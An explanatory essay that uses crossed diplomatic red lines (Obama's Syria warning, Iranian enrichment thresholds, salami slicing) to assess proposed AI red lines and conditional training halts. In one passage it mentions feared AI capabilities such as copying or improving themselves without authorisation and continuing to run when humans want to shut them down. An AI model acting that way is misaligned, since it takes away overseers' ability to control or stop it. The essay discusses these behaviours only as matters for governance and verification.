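# Crossed red lines in diplomacy and arms control as precedents for AI triggers

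## What a red line is and what an AI trigger is

In diplomacy, a red line is a declared limit backed by a stated or implied threat to respond if someone crosses it. Governments have drawn such lines around chemical weapons, uranium enrichment and missile tests, and in several well-known cases the other side crossed them and little happened. The United States held back from military strikes after Syria's government used chemical weapons in 2013. Iran enriched uranium to 20 percent and later to 60 percent. North Korea kept testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles over the objections of much stronger states.

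People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence now propose similar limits. A developer would stop training a model, or a government would force the developer to stop, once the model could do some specified dangerous thing. The diplomatic record is evidence about whether anyone would keep such a promise. But people use "red line" for several different arrangements, and confusing them makes the record easy to misread.

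### The parts of a red line

*Crossing the Red Line* (Robinson, Diehl and Pack, 2014) treats red lines as a form of coercive diplomacy, the use of threats to reach a policy goal. A state or group of states tells another state that certain conduct may bring punishment or some other response. This description has four parts: a declarer, who sets the limit and would have to respond; a target, whose conduct the declarer wants to restrain; a threshold, the act or measurement that marks the limit; and the response itself. It also assumes some way to detect a crossing, which is easy to forget until states dispute whether one occurred.

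Suppose two countries share a river. The upstream country is filling a reservoir behind a new dam, and the downstream president announces that if the water rises above 100 metres, her country will stop selling its neighbour electricity. Each part of that line could be firm or loose:

| Part | Clear version | Vague or weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Declarer | A president who can cut the supply by decree | A river alliance whose six members must all agree first |
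| Target | The government that owns the dam | "Those responsible", where a private firm runs the dam |
| Threshold | Water above 100 metres | "An unacceptable amount" of water |
| Detection | A gauge that both countries can read | The upstream country's own yearly report |
| Response | No electricity until the level falls | "Serious consequences" |

Each row can change independently of the others. An exact height is of little use if only the upstream country can read the gauge. Even a perfect gauge doesn't help a president who has promised only unspecified "consequences".

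Declarers sometimes choose to be vague. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese mainland held by the rival government on Formosa (Taiwan). President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether they read it as the start of an assault on Formosa itself. Other commitments stay vague, Schelling thought, because nobody can define them in full detail. No government goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, so some trespasses are always too minor to trigger the threat, and usually neither side knows exactly where the threshold is. Targets can exploit this, for instance by salami slicing, advancing in steps that are each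 too small to provoke the response that the whole advance would.

### Threats, treaties and milestones

Commentary tends to run together three things that work differently.

One kind of red line is a limit that a government declares along with a threat. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a line on a chart at the United Nations to mark the stage of uranium enrichment that Iran would not be allowed to pass. The implied threat was military action. This example has all five parts, though some are loosely defined.

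Another kind of red line is a limit that states write into a treaty or resolution. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but its text does not commit the parties to bomb or blockade a violator. Written limits and declared threats also tend to apply at different stages of weapons development. Robinson and colleagues read the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as prohibiting only the actual production of nuclear weapons, so a state may claim a right to nearly every earlier step. A government that wants to stop a bomb can draw its line early, say at highly enriched uranium, but then it threatens to punish something the target can defend as lawful. If it draws the line late, the target already has the means to build a weapon. The ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, and there is no obvious early stage at which to draw a line, which may be why declared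 lines on chemical weapons have mostly concerned their use.

Observers also call some milestones red lines afterwards, though nobody had threatened anything. When East Germany put up the Berlin Wall in 1961, the United States had made no clear commitment to stop it, but some people were still disappointed. According to Schelling, the United States had let an expectation grow that it might act, and then had to argue that it had lost nothing rightfully its own. So crossing an undeclared limit can still harm the government expected to enforce it. Such cases cannot show whether governments carry out their threats, because no threat was made.

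Every case, including Syria, Iran and North Korea, needs to be checked against this distinction before anyone counts it as a broken promise. A single act can fall under two of the headings. The use of poison gas in Syria violated an international ban and crossed a limit that President Obama had personally declared. The ban and the declaration called for different things from different parties.

### Deterrence and compellence

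Schelling distinguished between two uses of threats. Deterrence is the use of threats to keep someone from starting something. He coined the word "compellence" for the use of threats to make someone act, which includes making them stop or reverse what they have already begun.

Deterring and compelling differ in who has to move first. To deter, the declarer sets up the threat and waits. The target must take the overt step, and if the threat works, nothing happens. To compel, the declarer has to start something, or irrevocably commit to starting it, and usually has to keep it up until the target gives way. Schelling illustrates the difference with cars. A driver who has parked across the road has already done his part, and the oncoming driver decides whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to go so fast that he can no longer stop, which is much harder to arrange.

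Getting a target back over a red line it has crossed requires compellence, which is difficult mostly because the threatener has to act first. In the river example, the president only had to be believed while the water was below 100 metres. If it now stands at 110, she must actually cut off the electricity and lose the income every month until the pressure works. She also needs a deadline, since without one the neighbour can always put off complying, but the deadline must leave enough time for the reservoir to drain. She has to say how far the water must fall too, because "go back", unlike "stop where you are", doesn't specify a level.

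The target must also believe the declarer's assurance that compliance will end the matter. Schelling thought people overlook this requirement. Without such an assurance, a threat gives the target no choice. A target that stays behind a deterrent line sees the assurance kept every day, but one that has been told to retreat a mile has only the declarer's word that she won't then demand a second.

Compellence sometimes works. In June 1945 French troops occupied a province in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more supplies until it left. The French depended entirely on those supplies and gave in. Truman could keep up that pressure for as long as he liked without firing on an ally. Few of those who declared red lines in the nuclear and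 chemical cases have had such a convenient way to apply pressure.

The boundary between deterrence and compellence is not sharp. A demand to stop something already under way resembles compellence, because the declarer may have to act first. But if a crossing takes time to complete, unlike a single irreversible act, resistance after it has begun may still change the target's mind. Writers also classify cases differently. Robinson and colleagues classify Israel's line on Iranian enrichment as compellence, because Israel drew it in response to where it expected Iran to go. By Schelling's test of who moves first, it seems to have been deterrence until Iran reached the line.

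Successful deterrence is harder to identify than successful compellence. Everyone can see a target comply with a demand, but when a red line isn't crossed, nobody can be sure the line was the reason. The famous red lines are therefore likely to be the ones that failed, and a list of them is poor evidence of how often such threats work.

### Inspectors and the Security Council

In the nuclear and chemical cases, the bodies that detect a crossing are usually not the ones that respond to it.

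Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, called the enrichment level, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. The enrichment level is an attractive threshold because inspectors can measure it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this when it inspects civilian nuclear material, and it reports what it finds. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects under the chemical weapons treaty and has overseen the destruction of every stockpile that states declared to it, more than 72,000 tonnes, but a state can hide what it does not declare.

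Neither body can punish anyone. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members or authorise force, and its resolutions need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, France or Britain. Robinson and colleagues argue that a target backed by one of those five can often assume that sanctions will come only from the state that made the threat. If that state acts without the Council, international law allows it to use force only in self-defence against an armed attack, and enriching uranium is not an armed attack. They think these constraints make red lines less credible, meaning that the target thinks a response is less likely. They concede that legal considerations are not always decisive, and states have used force without the Council's approval.

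### AI triggers and conditional halts

An AI trigger is a stated capability or behaviour of an AI system that is supposed to set off an agreed response. For the most serious dangers, the response most often discussed is a conditional halt, a commitment to stop training if and only if a model meets the trigger. Unlike a plain pause, a conditional halt lets work continue until then.

The best-known attempt to get governments to set such limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Its signatories urge governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 and to make those lines operational, with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua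 Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The definition includes no threat, so it is closer to a treaty limit than to Netanyahu's chart. They leave the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but they give two sorts of example. Some concern what people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern what AI systems can do: help to develop weapons of mass destruction, attack well-defended infrastructure without human help, copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, or keep running when humans have lost control and want to shut them down. Only the second sort could sensibly trigger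 a halt to training, since a ban on mass surveillance, for example, would restrain the police but not stop a developer from training its models.

The organisers cite OpenAI's safety policy as a working example of a conditional halt. If a model reaches a critical level of skill at cyberattack, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a critical standard. Compared with the five parts of a red line, this policy is unusual because OpenAI declares the limit, is its target, tests for the crossing, carries out the response and decides when the halt is over. In CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the Call's organisers and a partner group object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to turn those limits into a common, independently verified threshold,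 beginning with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.

The Call's organisers would have governments declare the limits by treaty. National regulators would license advanced systems, order audits and impose penalties, and a technical body modelled on the IAEA would check compliance.

That body would have to measure something less clearly defined than an enrichment level. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", where it is hard to say whether a system that gathers more computing power to finish a harmless task has crossed a line. The essay also puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show before deployment that a system will stay within the line, much as the operator of a nuclear plant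 must. It concludes that developers probably cannot show this for many current language models. A halt to training also raises the compellence problem, because it asks a developer to stop something already in progress.

The end-of-2026 deadline for an operational agreement with enforcement was ambitious even by the organisers' own plan. Under their suggested steps, governments would only be starting negotiations by then, through a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers. No one attached a consequence to missing the deadline.

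Governments did act in the autumn of 2026. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November, six countries and ten AI companies signed a declaration in Paris that promises shutdown mechanisms. It contains no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). On 24 November, with five weeks left in the year, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within another year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

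The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the meeting against letting international dialogue "drift toward global governance". Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes President Trump telling the General Assembly that same week that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. The United States is home to several of the companies that any international limit on AI would bind, and it can veto any response that has to go through the Council.

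## Four weaknesses in where a line is drawn

Even a target that believes a threat can get past a red line by finding a move the threat doesn't quite cover. The political scientist Dan Altman built a theory on that search in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015). He described one side in a crisis taking what it can by fait accompli, a single unilateral move, while the other draws lines to deter such moves. Earlier scholars had usually described a crisis as a contest of nerve, in which each government tries to convince the other that it is willing to fight. Altman collected every seizure of territory by fait accompli since 1918. He found that states gained land this way far more often than by coercing another state into handing it over, and that two-thirds of the seizures were in grey areas, such as islands between two countries or ambiguous stretches of border.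 That share alone doesn't prove that unclear lines invite land grabs, since states have less reason to quarrel over land whose ownership is settled.

In 2017 Altman and Nicholas Miller applied the theory to nuclear programmes. They argued that a threshold can be arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete, and that each weakness lets the target advance with less risk of punishment.

### What each weakness means

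The downstream president's threat to stop selling electricity if the reservoir passes 100 metres can illustrate all four.

A threshold is arbitrary if only the declaration sets it apart from the points on either side. Water at 101 metres does about as much harm as at 99. If the neighbour lets the level reach 101, the president has to explain to her own voters why one metre is worth the lost income from electricity sales. If she lets it pass, she will find it no easier to punish 102. Arbitrary thresholds therefore invite salami slicing, in which the other side goes past the line in small steps.

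A threshold is imprecise if the two sides could know all the facts and still disagree about whether an act crossed it. If the president had forbidden "a dangerous level" of water, her neighbour could fill the reservoir to 105 metres and argue that this was safe. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, describes how the Soviet Union might have taken West Berlin this way. After some border clashes, Moscow sends in a division to keep things calm. The corridor to the city is then closed, on the grounds that this is an exercise of sovereignty. As the city runs short of supplies, East Germany offers to provide them. None of these steps plainly counts as the "invasion" the Americans had promised to resist.

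A threshold is unverifiable if the declarer cannot tell, confidently enough and in time to act, whether it has been crossed. Here both sides agree on what would count as a crossing, and the target's best tactic is to hide or deny the act. The president has this problem if only her neighbour can read the gauge.

Finally, a threshold is incomplete if the target can bring about what the declarer fears without crossing it. The neighbour could keep the reservoir at 99 metres and divert the river through a canal. A government that forbids another to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel but ignores uranium enrichment leaves open a second way to make a bomb.

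Each of these weaknesses is a matter of degree, and fixing one may not reduce the others. "No enrichment above 20 percent", for example, is precise but still arbitrary.

Thomas Schelling had already explained why some limits hold up better than others. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The main merit of each choice was that each person could expect the other to think of it too. Adversaries who cannot negotiate openly also tend to settle on conspicuous limits, such as rivers and national borders. Poison gas is one of his examples in the extracts from *Arms and Influence* in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. Both sides can recognise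 "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom, which two enemies are unlikely to answer in the same way. Slicing is harder at a conspicuous limit because even a small violation plainly differs in kind from anything that came before.

### Salami slicing in numbers

*Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the metaphor at least as far back as Hungary in the late 1940s, when the Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, like slices of salami. Schelling later applied the idea to how each superpower nibbled at the other's sphere of influence.

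Suppose a complete violation would do the declarer 100 units of harm, and responding would do it 30. If the target commits the whole violation at once, the declarer responds, because 30 is less than 100. If the target instead divides the violation into ten steps that each do 10 units of harm, the declarer lets each step pass, because responding would do it more harm than the step. It never responds, so it ends up suffering all 100 units of harm from the violation.

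Comparing 10 with 30 is short-sighted because it leaves out the steps still to come. A declarer that expects all ten steps, and believes that one response would stop them, should answer the first, giving up 30 to avoid losing 100. The benefit of responding shrinks with each unanswered step. After seven, only 30 is left to save, so a response breaks even. If a response has only an even chance of working, it breaks even after four steps, when 60 is left.

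Even a far-sighted government might wait, mainly because it doesn't know that there will be ten steps. It can let one step pass and respond only if the target continues. Waiting loses 10 for certain but saves the 30 if the target stops by itself, so it is the better choice whenever the chance of that is more than one in three. The target can encourage this hope by pausing or offering talks, and the declarer can reason the same way at the next step.

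Domestic politics pushes in the same direction. The leader who responds takes the loss of 30 now, publicly, over a step that looks trivial, while a successor may suffer most of the losses from doing nothing. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) reviews how governments have dealt with states close to building a bomb and finds that leaders tend to procrastinate, either because they hope better information will settle the doubts or because they want to avoid a failure while they are in office.

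Even without these doubts, foresight may not be enough. In political scientist James Fearon's model of territorial bargaining, one state repeatedly sets a new division of land, and the other must accept it or go to war. The land a state holds in one period determines its odds of winning a war in the next, so every concession makes later resistance harder. Both states understand this, yet the model's only equilibrium resembles salami tactics. The state taking land can keep each slice small enough that the other would rather accept the loss and a weaker future position than fight.

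Governments take territory slice by slice less often than the arithmetic might suggest. Altman and Miller found only a few cases since 1918 in which one state repeatedly took land from another this way, including Germany in the 1930s and the disputes over the Spratly Islands. This may be because land usually has recognised borders. The tactic may be better suited to uranium enrichment, which has few natural stopping points between reactor fuel and weapons material.

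### Five places to draw a nuclear line

The table applies the four tests to five lines a government might draw against another country's nuclear programme. The scores are rough and assume that international inspectors have access to the country's declared plants.

| Line | Arbitrary? | Imprecise? | Unverifiable? | Incomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed enrichment percentage, such as 20 | Yes | No | Slightly: hidden plants | Yes: larger stocks below the limit |
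| 90 percent enrichment | Slightly | No | Slightly: hidden plants | Partly: a stock just below 90 percent |
| Work on a warhead | No | Yes | Yes | Yes: enrichment can continue |
| Possession of a weapon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes: parts ready to assemble |
| A nuclear test | No | Slightly | Slightly | Yes: untested weapons |

A nuclear test is the most conspicuous of the five. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, sets out the case for drawing the line there, which he takes largely from the political scientist Jacques Hymans. States have regularly announced their arrival as nuclear powers with a test, and this line doesn't treat a country as guilty merely because it holds nuclear material, as Japan does. But a state could accumulate enough material for several bombs and hide it in many places before testing one device, leaving an attacker with far more targets to find. A state can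 also build weapons without testing. In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site and pressed it to stop. South Africa never carried out the test, but Levite and Dalton point out that it went on to build a handful of weapons in secret.

Drawing the line at possession of a weapon doesn't solve this, because it's unclear when possession begins. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons but doesn't define either verb. In 1970 leaked American intelligence described Israel as having parts ready for quick assembly, with only the "last wire" missing. Pakistan reportedly kept its fissile cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart in the early 1990s. Levite and Dalton propose that a state has reached the nuclear threshold when it could build one device within roughly three to six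 months of deciding to, and has passed it once it has made the cores and other components. But they acknowledge that analysts have no agreed definition, and that two well-informed experts could reach quite different conclusions about the same country.

This caused a disagreement between the US and Israeli governments. President Obama's line was "no nuclear weapon", and Netanyahu's was "no nuclear weapons capability". According to Hymans and Gratias, Netanyahu's position assumes that a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium is practically equivalent to a bomb. The IAEA puts that quantity at 25 kilograms.

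Work on a warhead is closer to what the declarer fears than enrichment is, but it is very hard for outsiders to see. The IAEA's routine mandate covers nuclear material, so no international body regularly checks for weapon design, which can go on in computers and small workshops. Much of the evidence is also open to argument. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha 2024), a paper for an American advocacy institute that wants a firm line on Iran, quotes a July 2024 report by the US Director of National Intelligence that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position" it to produce a device if it chose to. The activities included computer modelling, which Washington had privately warned Tehran about, but a government could hardly ask its allies to support air strikes over such work.

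Enrichment levels can at least be measured. But a limit set at a low or middling percentage is easy to exceed in small steps, and Pakistan passed an American limit of 5 percent in the 1980s. Such a limit is also easy to get around. Lebovic points out that extra centrifuges making low-enriched uranium, which could eventually supply a whole arsenal, are at least as threatening as a bigger stock of 20 percent uranium.

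Eric Brewer and Nicholas Miller argued in 2021 for drawing the line at 90 percent enrichment, which does better on these tests than the alternatives. It can still be measured, and it is much less arbitrary than 20 percent because people associate 90 percent with weapons. In January 2012 the CIA director, David Petraeus, told the Senate that enriching to weapons grade would be a "tell-tale indicator" because it had no commercial use. A state that did so would struggle to find an innocent explanation.

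A line at 90 percent enrichment still has gaps. A country could enrich uranium in a hidden plant, use plutonium instead, or build up a large stock at 60 percent and stop there. The four tests measure how easily a target can get around a line, but not how much time the declarer has once the target crosses it. Going from a large stock at 60 percent to 90 percent is quick, so a government that chooses 90 percent has to prepare its response in advance and be willing to use it within days or weeks.

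### Measuring capability or judging intent

Lebovic thinks that this way of choosing lines directs attention to the wrong thing. During the Cold War, American hawks and doves argued for decades about missile numbers, payloads and treaty loopholes, but he thinks their real disagreement was over what the Soviet Union wanted and how much risk it would accept to get it. When Moscow agreed to on-site inspections and arms cuts at the end of the 1980s, the hawks changed their minds about Soviet aims. The measurements then mattered less, although the structure of Soviet nuclear forces had not significantly changed.

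He sees the same confusion over Iran. Japan and South Korea have more developed nuclear industries than Iran but cause far less alarm, so capability cannot be what worries people. Those who think Iran has little use for a bomb prefer distant or vague lines, while those who think it would use one to attack or bully its neighbours want the line close. Both groups argue about centrifuges, although they disagree about what Iran would do with a bomb.

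This is a persuasive explanation of why governments draw lines where they do. It is less helpful to a government deciding when to act, because outsiders are most likely to be wrong about intentions. Lebovic's own example is the American intelligence estimate of October 2002, which concluded that Iraq had large holdings of banned weapons. The analysts held too firmly to a belief about Iraq, and the lack of inspections made that belief harder to correct. Governments that disagree about Iran's aims can still agree on a reading from an enrichment plant, which matters if they have to impose sanctions together.

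A well-chosen threshold can also reveal something about intent. Enrichment to 90 percent, unlike enrichment to 20 percent, is consistent with very few purposes. But the declarer still has to judge intent. Levite and Dalton conclude that once Iran was close to a bomb, how grave the danger looked depended mainly on how one judged its leaders' intentions. The declarer has to make that judgement when it picks the line, because reopening the question after every crossing gives the target more time.

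### Clear lines and vague ones

The target may also learn from a precise limit how far it can safely go. Tandler (2012), in *The Thin Red Line*, found this problem in the Obama administration's statements on Iran. Senior officials had named 90 percent enrichment, and little else, as a good indicator that Iran was building a weapon. Iran could infer that the United States would tolerate any enrichment below 90 percent, at any pace, and perhaps weapon design too. It could then move step by step until it was close to having a bomb. Inspections can make this easier. Levite and Dalton warn that a state may use the IAEA's reports to document its growing stock of material and show that it is following the rules.

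The risk is real, but a vaguer line would only partly reduce it. Every limit short of a total ban permits something, and a target can find out what a vague limit permits by testing it. A better test of a line is whether the declarer could accept a target that stopped just short of it. If not, the line is in the wrong place or needs other lines before it. A government can reserve force for enrichment to 90 percent and still impose sanctions over enrichment to 60. Tandler herself noted that the administration was trying to prevent activities that it would probably have tolerated if prevention failed. But this approach requires lesser responses, because everything below the line goes unpunished when the only threat is a very large one.

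Some strategists prefer to leave the line vague, as President Eisenhower did over Quemoy. An opinion piece in The Hill credits his ambiguity with deterring attacks on Taiwan and West Berlin. A leader who spells out the line may end up in a fight nobody wanted, simply to avoid looking weak. Scott Sagan called a version of this the "commitment trap" in 2000. He was writing about hints by the United States that it might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. If the hints failed to deter an attack, a president could feel bound to use nuclear weapons merely because of what he had said.

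Sagan's trap concerns the response. A government can avoid it by threatening only what it would be willing to do, or by leaving the punishment open, and in either case it can still be clear about what it forbids. Altman later found that American officials combined clear demands with unclear consequences during the Cuban missile crisis. T. Clifton Morgan and colleagues collected data on sanctions threats between 1971 and 2000 that fit this approach. In their data, 74 percent of threats were specific about the demand, and these succeeded more often than the rest. Only 47 percent were specific about the punishment. The comparison is only suggestive, since governments may be more specific when they are already confident of success.

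Vagueness about the threshold can keep a coalition together when its members disagree, and it may restrain a cautious target that would rather not find out where the limit is. But it mostly makes each step safer for a target that advances in small steps. Vagueness about the response can also reveal more than the declarer intends. When Iran threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz in January 2012, General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the United States would "take action and reopen the strait". Asked about an Iranian bomb a few weeks later, he said that preventing it "doesn't mean dropping bombs necessarily". Tandler concluded that the administration spoke plainly when it meant to use force, and Iran could conclude the same.

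Vagueness doesn't reliably protect a leader's reputation either. When President Obama warned Syria about chemical weapons in August 2012, he didn't specify how much use would be too much, how certain he would need to be, or how he would respond. Lebovic notes that critics still accused Obama of damaging American credibility when he failed to respond forcefully.

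## Syria: a clear prohibition with an undefined response

On 20 August 2012, seventeen months into Syria's civil war, a reporter at the White House asked President Obama whether he could see himself using the American military there, if only to keep the country's chemical weapons safe. Obama said he had not ordered any military engagement so far. According to the transcript quoted by The World (2016), he said the red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" and added, "That would change my calculus. That would change my equation."

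### What the words left open

Democracy Now!'s *Obama Threatens Military Action if Syria Uses Chemical Weapons* (2012) quotes another version of the warning, in which Obama spoke of "enormous consequences" if the United States saw chemical weapons being moved or used, without the words "whole bunch". A Syrian general comparing the two versions could conclude that a single shell would cross the line, or that it would take a large attack. Both versions also covered moving the weapons, which the army might do to keep them away from rebels. That September the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said that Syria had moved some of its stock to secure it. The administration did not treat this as crossing the line, and by December Obama was warning only against use.

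Obama was even vaguer about the response. A president's calculus can change without him doing anything, and neither sentence mentioned force. Klapper (2012), in *Obama calls WMD his 'red line' in Syria*, reported for the Associated Press that Obama had outlined the point at which he could feel forced to intervene militarily. That was a natural reading, since the question had been about the military, but it made his commitment sound more definite than it was.

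International law already drew a simpler line. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which Syria joined in 1968, bans the use of poison gas in war. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans possession. The Protocol's rule was Schelling's "no gas", whereas "a whole bunch" left open how much gas was too much. Aides later told *The New York Times* that the phrase was unscripted, which may explain the wording, but the White House had months to tighten it before anyone tested it.

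### Small attacks and a slow answer

On 19 March 2013 a chemical attack killed at least 20 people in Khan al-Assal, a government-held village near Aleppo. The government and the rebels blamed each other. Syria asked the United Nations to investigate only Khan al-Assal, but the UN wanted access to other sites as well. The dispute kept inspectors out of the country until August. Meanwhile, reports of small attacks came from Aleppo, the northern town of Saraqib and the suburbs of Damascus.

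In a letter to Congress on 25 April, the White House said American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, on a small scale. The White House also said that, given recent experience, intelligence assessments alone were not enough and the president wanted corroborated facts. Nobody could say for certain how the blood and soil samples had reached the laboratories.

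After the mistaken estimate on Iraq in 2002, this caution was reasonable, but it meant that the standard of proof also had to be settled after the crossing. Seven weeks later, on 13 June, Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser, announced that the agencies now had high confidence that the Syrian government had used sarin several times, killing between 100 and 150 people. He said the president would give military support to the armed opposition. Officials privately described this support as small arms and ammunition, and the first deliveries reportedly arrived only in September.

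Light weapons for the rebels did nothing to the units that had fired the gas, and were a modest response compared with the threatened "enormous consequences". The attacks look like the salami slicing described earlier, since each was too small and too doubtful to justify a war. It is less certain that President Bashar al-Assad was deliberately testing the limit. In September 2013 the German newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* reported that German intelligence had intercepted messages in which Syrian commanders asked for permission to use chemical weapons and the presidential palace refused. If that is right, officers acting without orders may have carried out some of the attacks, and a threat aimed at the president would not have directly deterred them.

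### Ghouta and the strike that did not come

Before dawn on 21 August 2013, a year and a day after Obama's press conference, rockets carrying sarin landed in Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus. UN inspectors had arrived in the city three days earlier to investigate earlier cases. Estimates of the death toll varied by a factor of five, largely because the people making them counted different things.

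| Source | Deaths | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 1,429, including at least 426 children | A preliminary intelligence assessment, with no published method |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | At least 350 | Intelligence and open sources, with no breakdown |
| French intelligence | At least 281, possibly about 1,500 | Bodies visible in videos for the low figure, modelling for the high one |
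| Médecins Sans Frontières | 355 | Deaths in three hospitals that the charity supported |

The hospital and video figures are minimums, since many victims never reached a hospital or appeared on film. The American figure is suspiciously exact for a preliminary estimate. Even the lowest figure was far too high for Obama to have called the attack small-scale. On 16 September, the UN inspectors reported clear and convincing evidence of rockets containing sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets. The American, British and French governments blamed Assad's forces, while Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

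American officials now argued for a strike on the grounds that the world had to enforce the ban on chemical weapons and the United States had to uphold the president's warning. According to *Fighting for Credibility*, a study of American threats from the Gulf War to Syria, Obama and his advisers linked these two arguments in every press conference and every appearance before Congress. Obama himself relied increasingly on the first. PolitiFact (2013) traced the change from August 2012, when he spoke only of his own calculus, through April 2013, when he began to describe a wider international interest. In Stockholm in September, he said that the world had set the red line. That was a fair description of the ban, but it did less to justify bombing, because most governments did not intend to enforce the ban that way.

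Britain dropped out first, after the House of Commons rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272 on 29 August. Several members who voted against the motion spoke about Iraq. The motion would not have authorised an attack, since the government had promised a second vote before British forces took part, but the prime minister, David Cameron, accepted the result as final.

American destroyers armed with cruise missiles were already in the eastern Mediterranean when Obama announced on 31 August that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. He said that he had the authority to act alone, but that the country would be stronger if its representatives agreed. A Senate committee backed him by ten votes to seven, but newspaper counts suggested that he would lose in the House of Representatives. The administration tried to win over doubters by making the operation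 sound smaller. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry called it "unbelievably small", a description unlikely to frighten Assad. Neither the full Senate nor the House ever voted on the strike.

### The disarmament deal

At the same press conference in London, a reporter asked Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to. Within hours the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, proposed almost exactly this, and Syria welcomed the proposal. Obama and President Vladimir Putin had discussed the idea a few days earlier at a summit in St Petersburg, although the proposal seemed to come about by accident.

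Kerry and Lavrov agreed a plan in Geneva on 14 September, the same day Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The plan required Syria to list its weapons within a week and to destroy everything, with inspectors present, by the middle of 2014. On 27 September the OPCW's executive council adopted a timetable, and the Security Council made it binding in Resolution 2118.

Resolution 2118 also set a new red line. If Syria failed to comply, or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons, the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force. This threshold was much clearer than Obama's, since it covered any use in any quantity. But the response was no firmer, because the Council would have to vote again before acting, and Russia, Assad's main ally, could veto any measure.

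The plan achieved more disarmament than most people had expected in the middle of a war. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The shipments ran months late, but the last declared chemicals left the port of Latakia on 23 June 2014. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea, and plants in several countries dealt with the rest. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals removed in 2014 have been destroyed, along with all 27 declared production facilities.

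### Chlorine and hidden sarin

The part of the deal that worked, the surrender of declared chemicals, did not cover chlorine. The Convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon, but states do not have to declare or surrender their ordinary chlorine because people need it to purify water. Syrian helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine on rebel-held villages in April 2014, while the declared chemicals were still on their way to the coast. The disarmament plan was incomplete in the sense set out earlier, because a government could surrender its sarin and still attack people with chlorine.

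The fullest count is in *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), a report by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend for the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin. They gathered reports of chemical attacks from public sources, Syrian partner organisations and witnesses, graded each incident by the strength of the evidence, and discarded those with too little support. They counted 336 attacks during the war, and attributed about 98 percent to the government and the rest to Islamic State. Around 90 percent, or roughly 300 attacks, came after Ghouta, the red-line crossing that nearly led to American strikes.

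The count shows how often the ban was broken, but it is a poor guide to how many people died. A barrel of chlorine that injured a dozen villagers counts as one attack, as does Ghouta. Chlorine is much less deadly than sarin, and no later attack killed nearly as many people as Ghouta did in August 2013. Schneider and Lütkefend think chlorine was still useful to the government because it drove people out of cellars where they could shelter from ordinary bombs, and so formed part of a wider campaign to make life in rebel areas unbearable.

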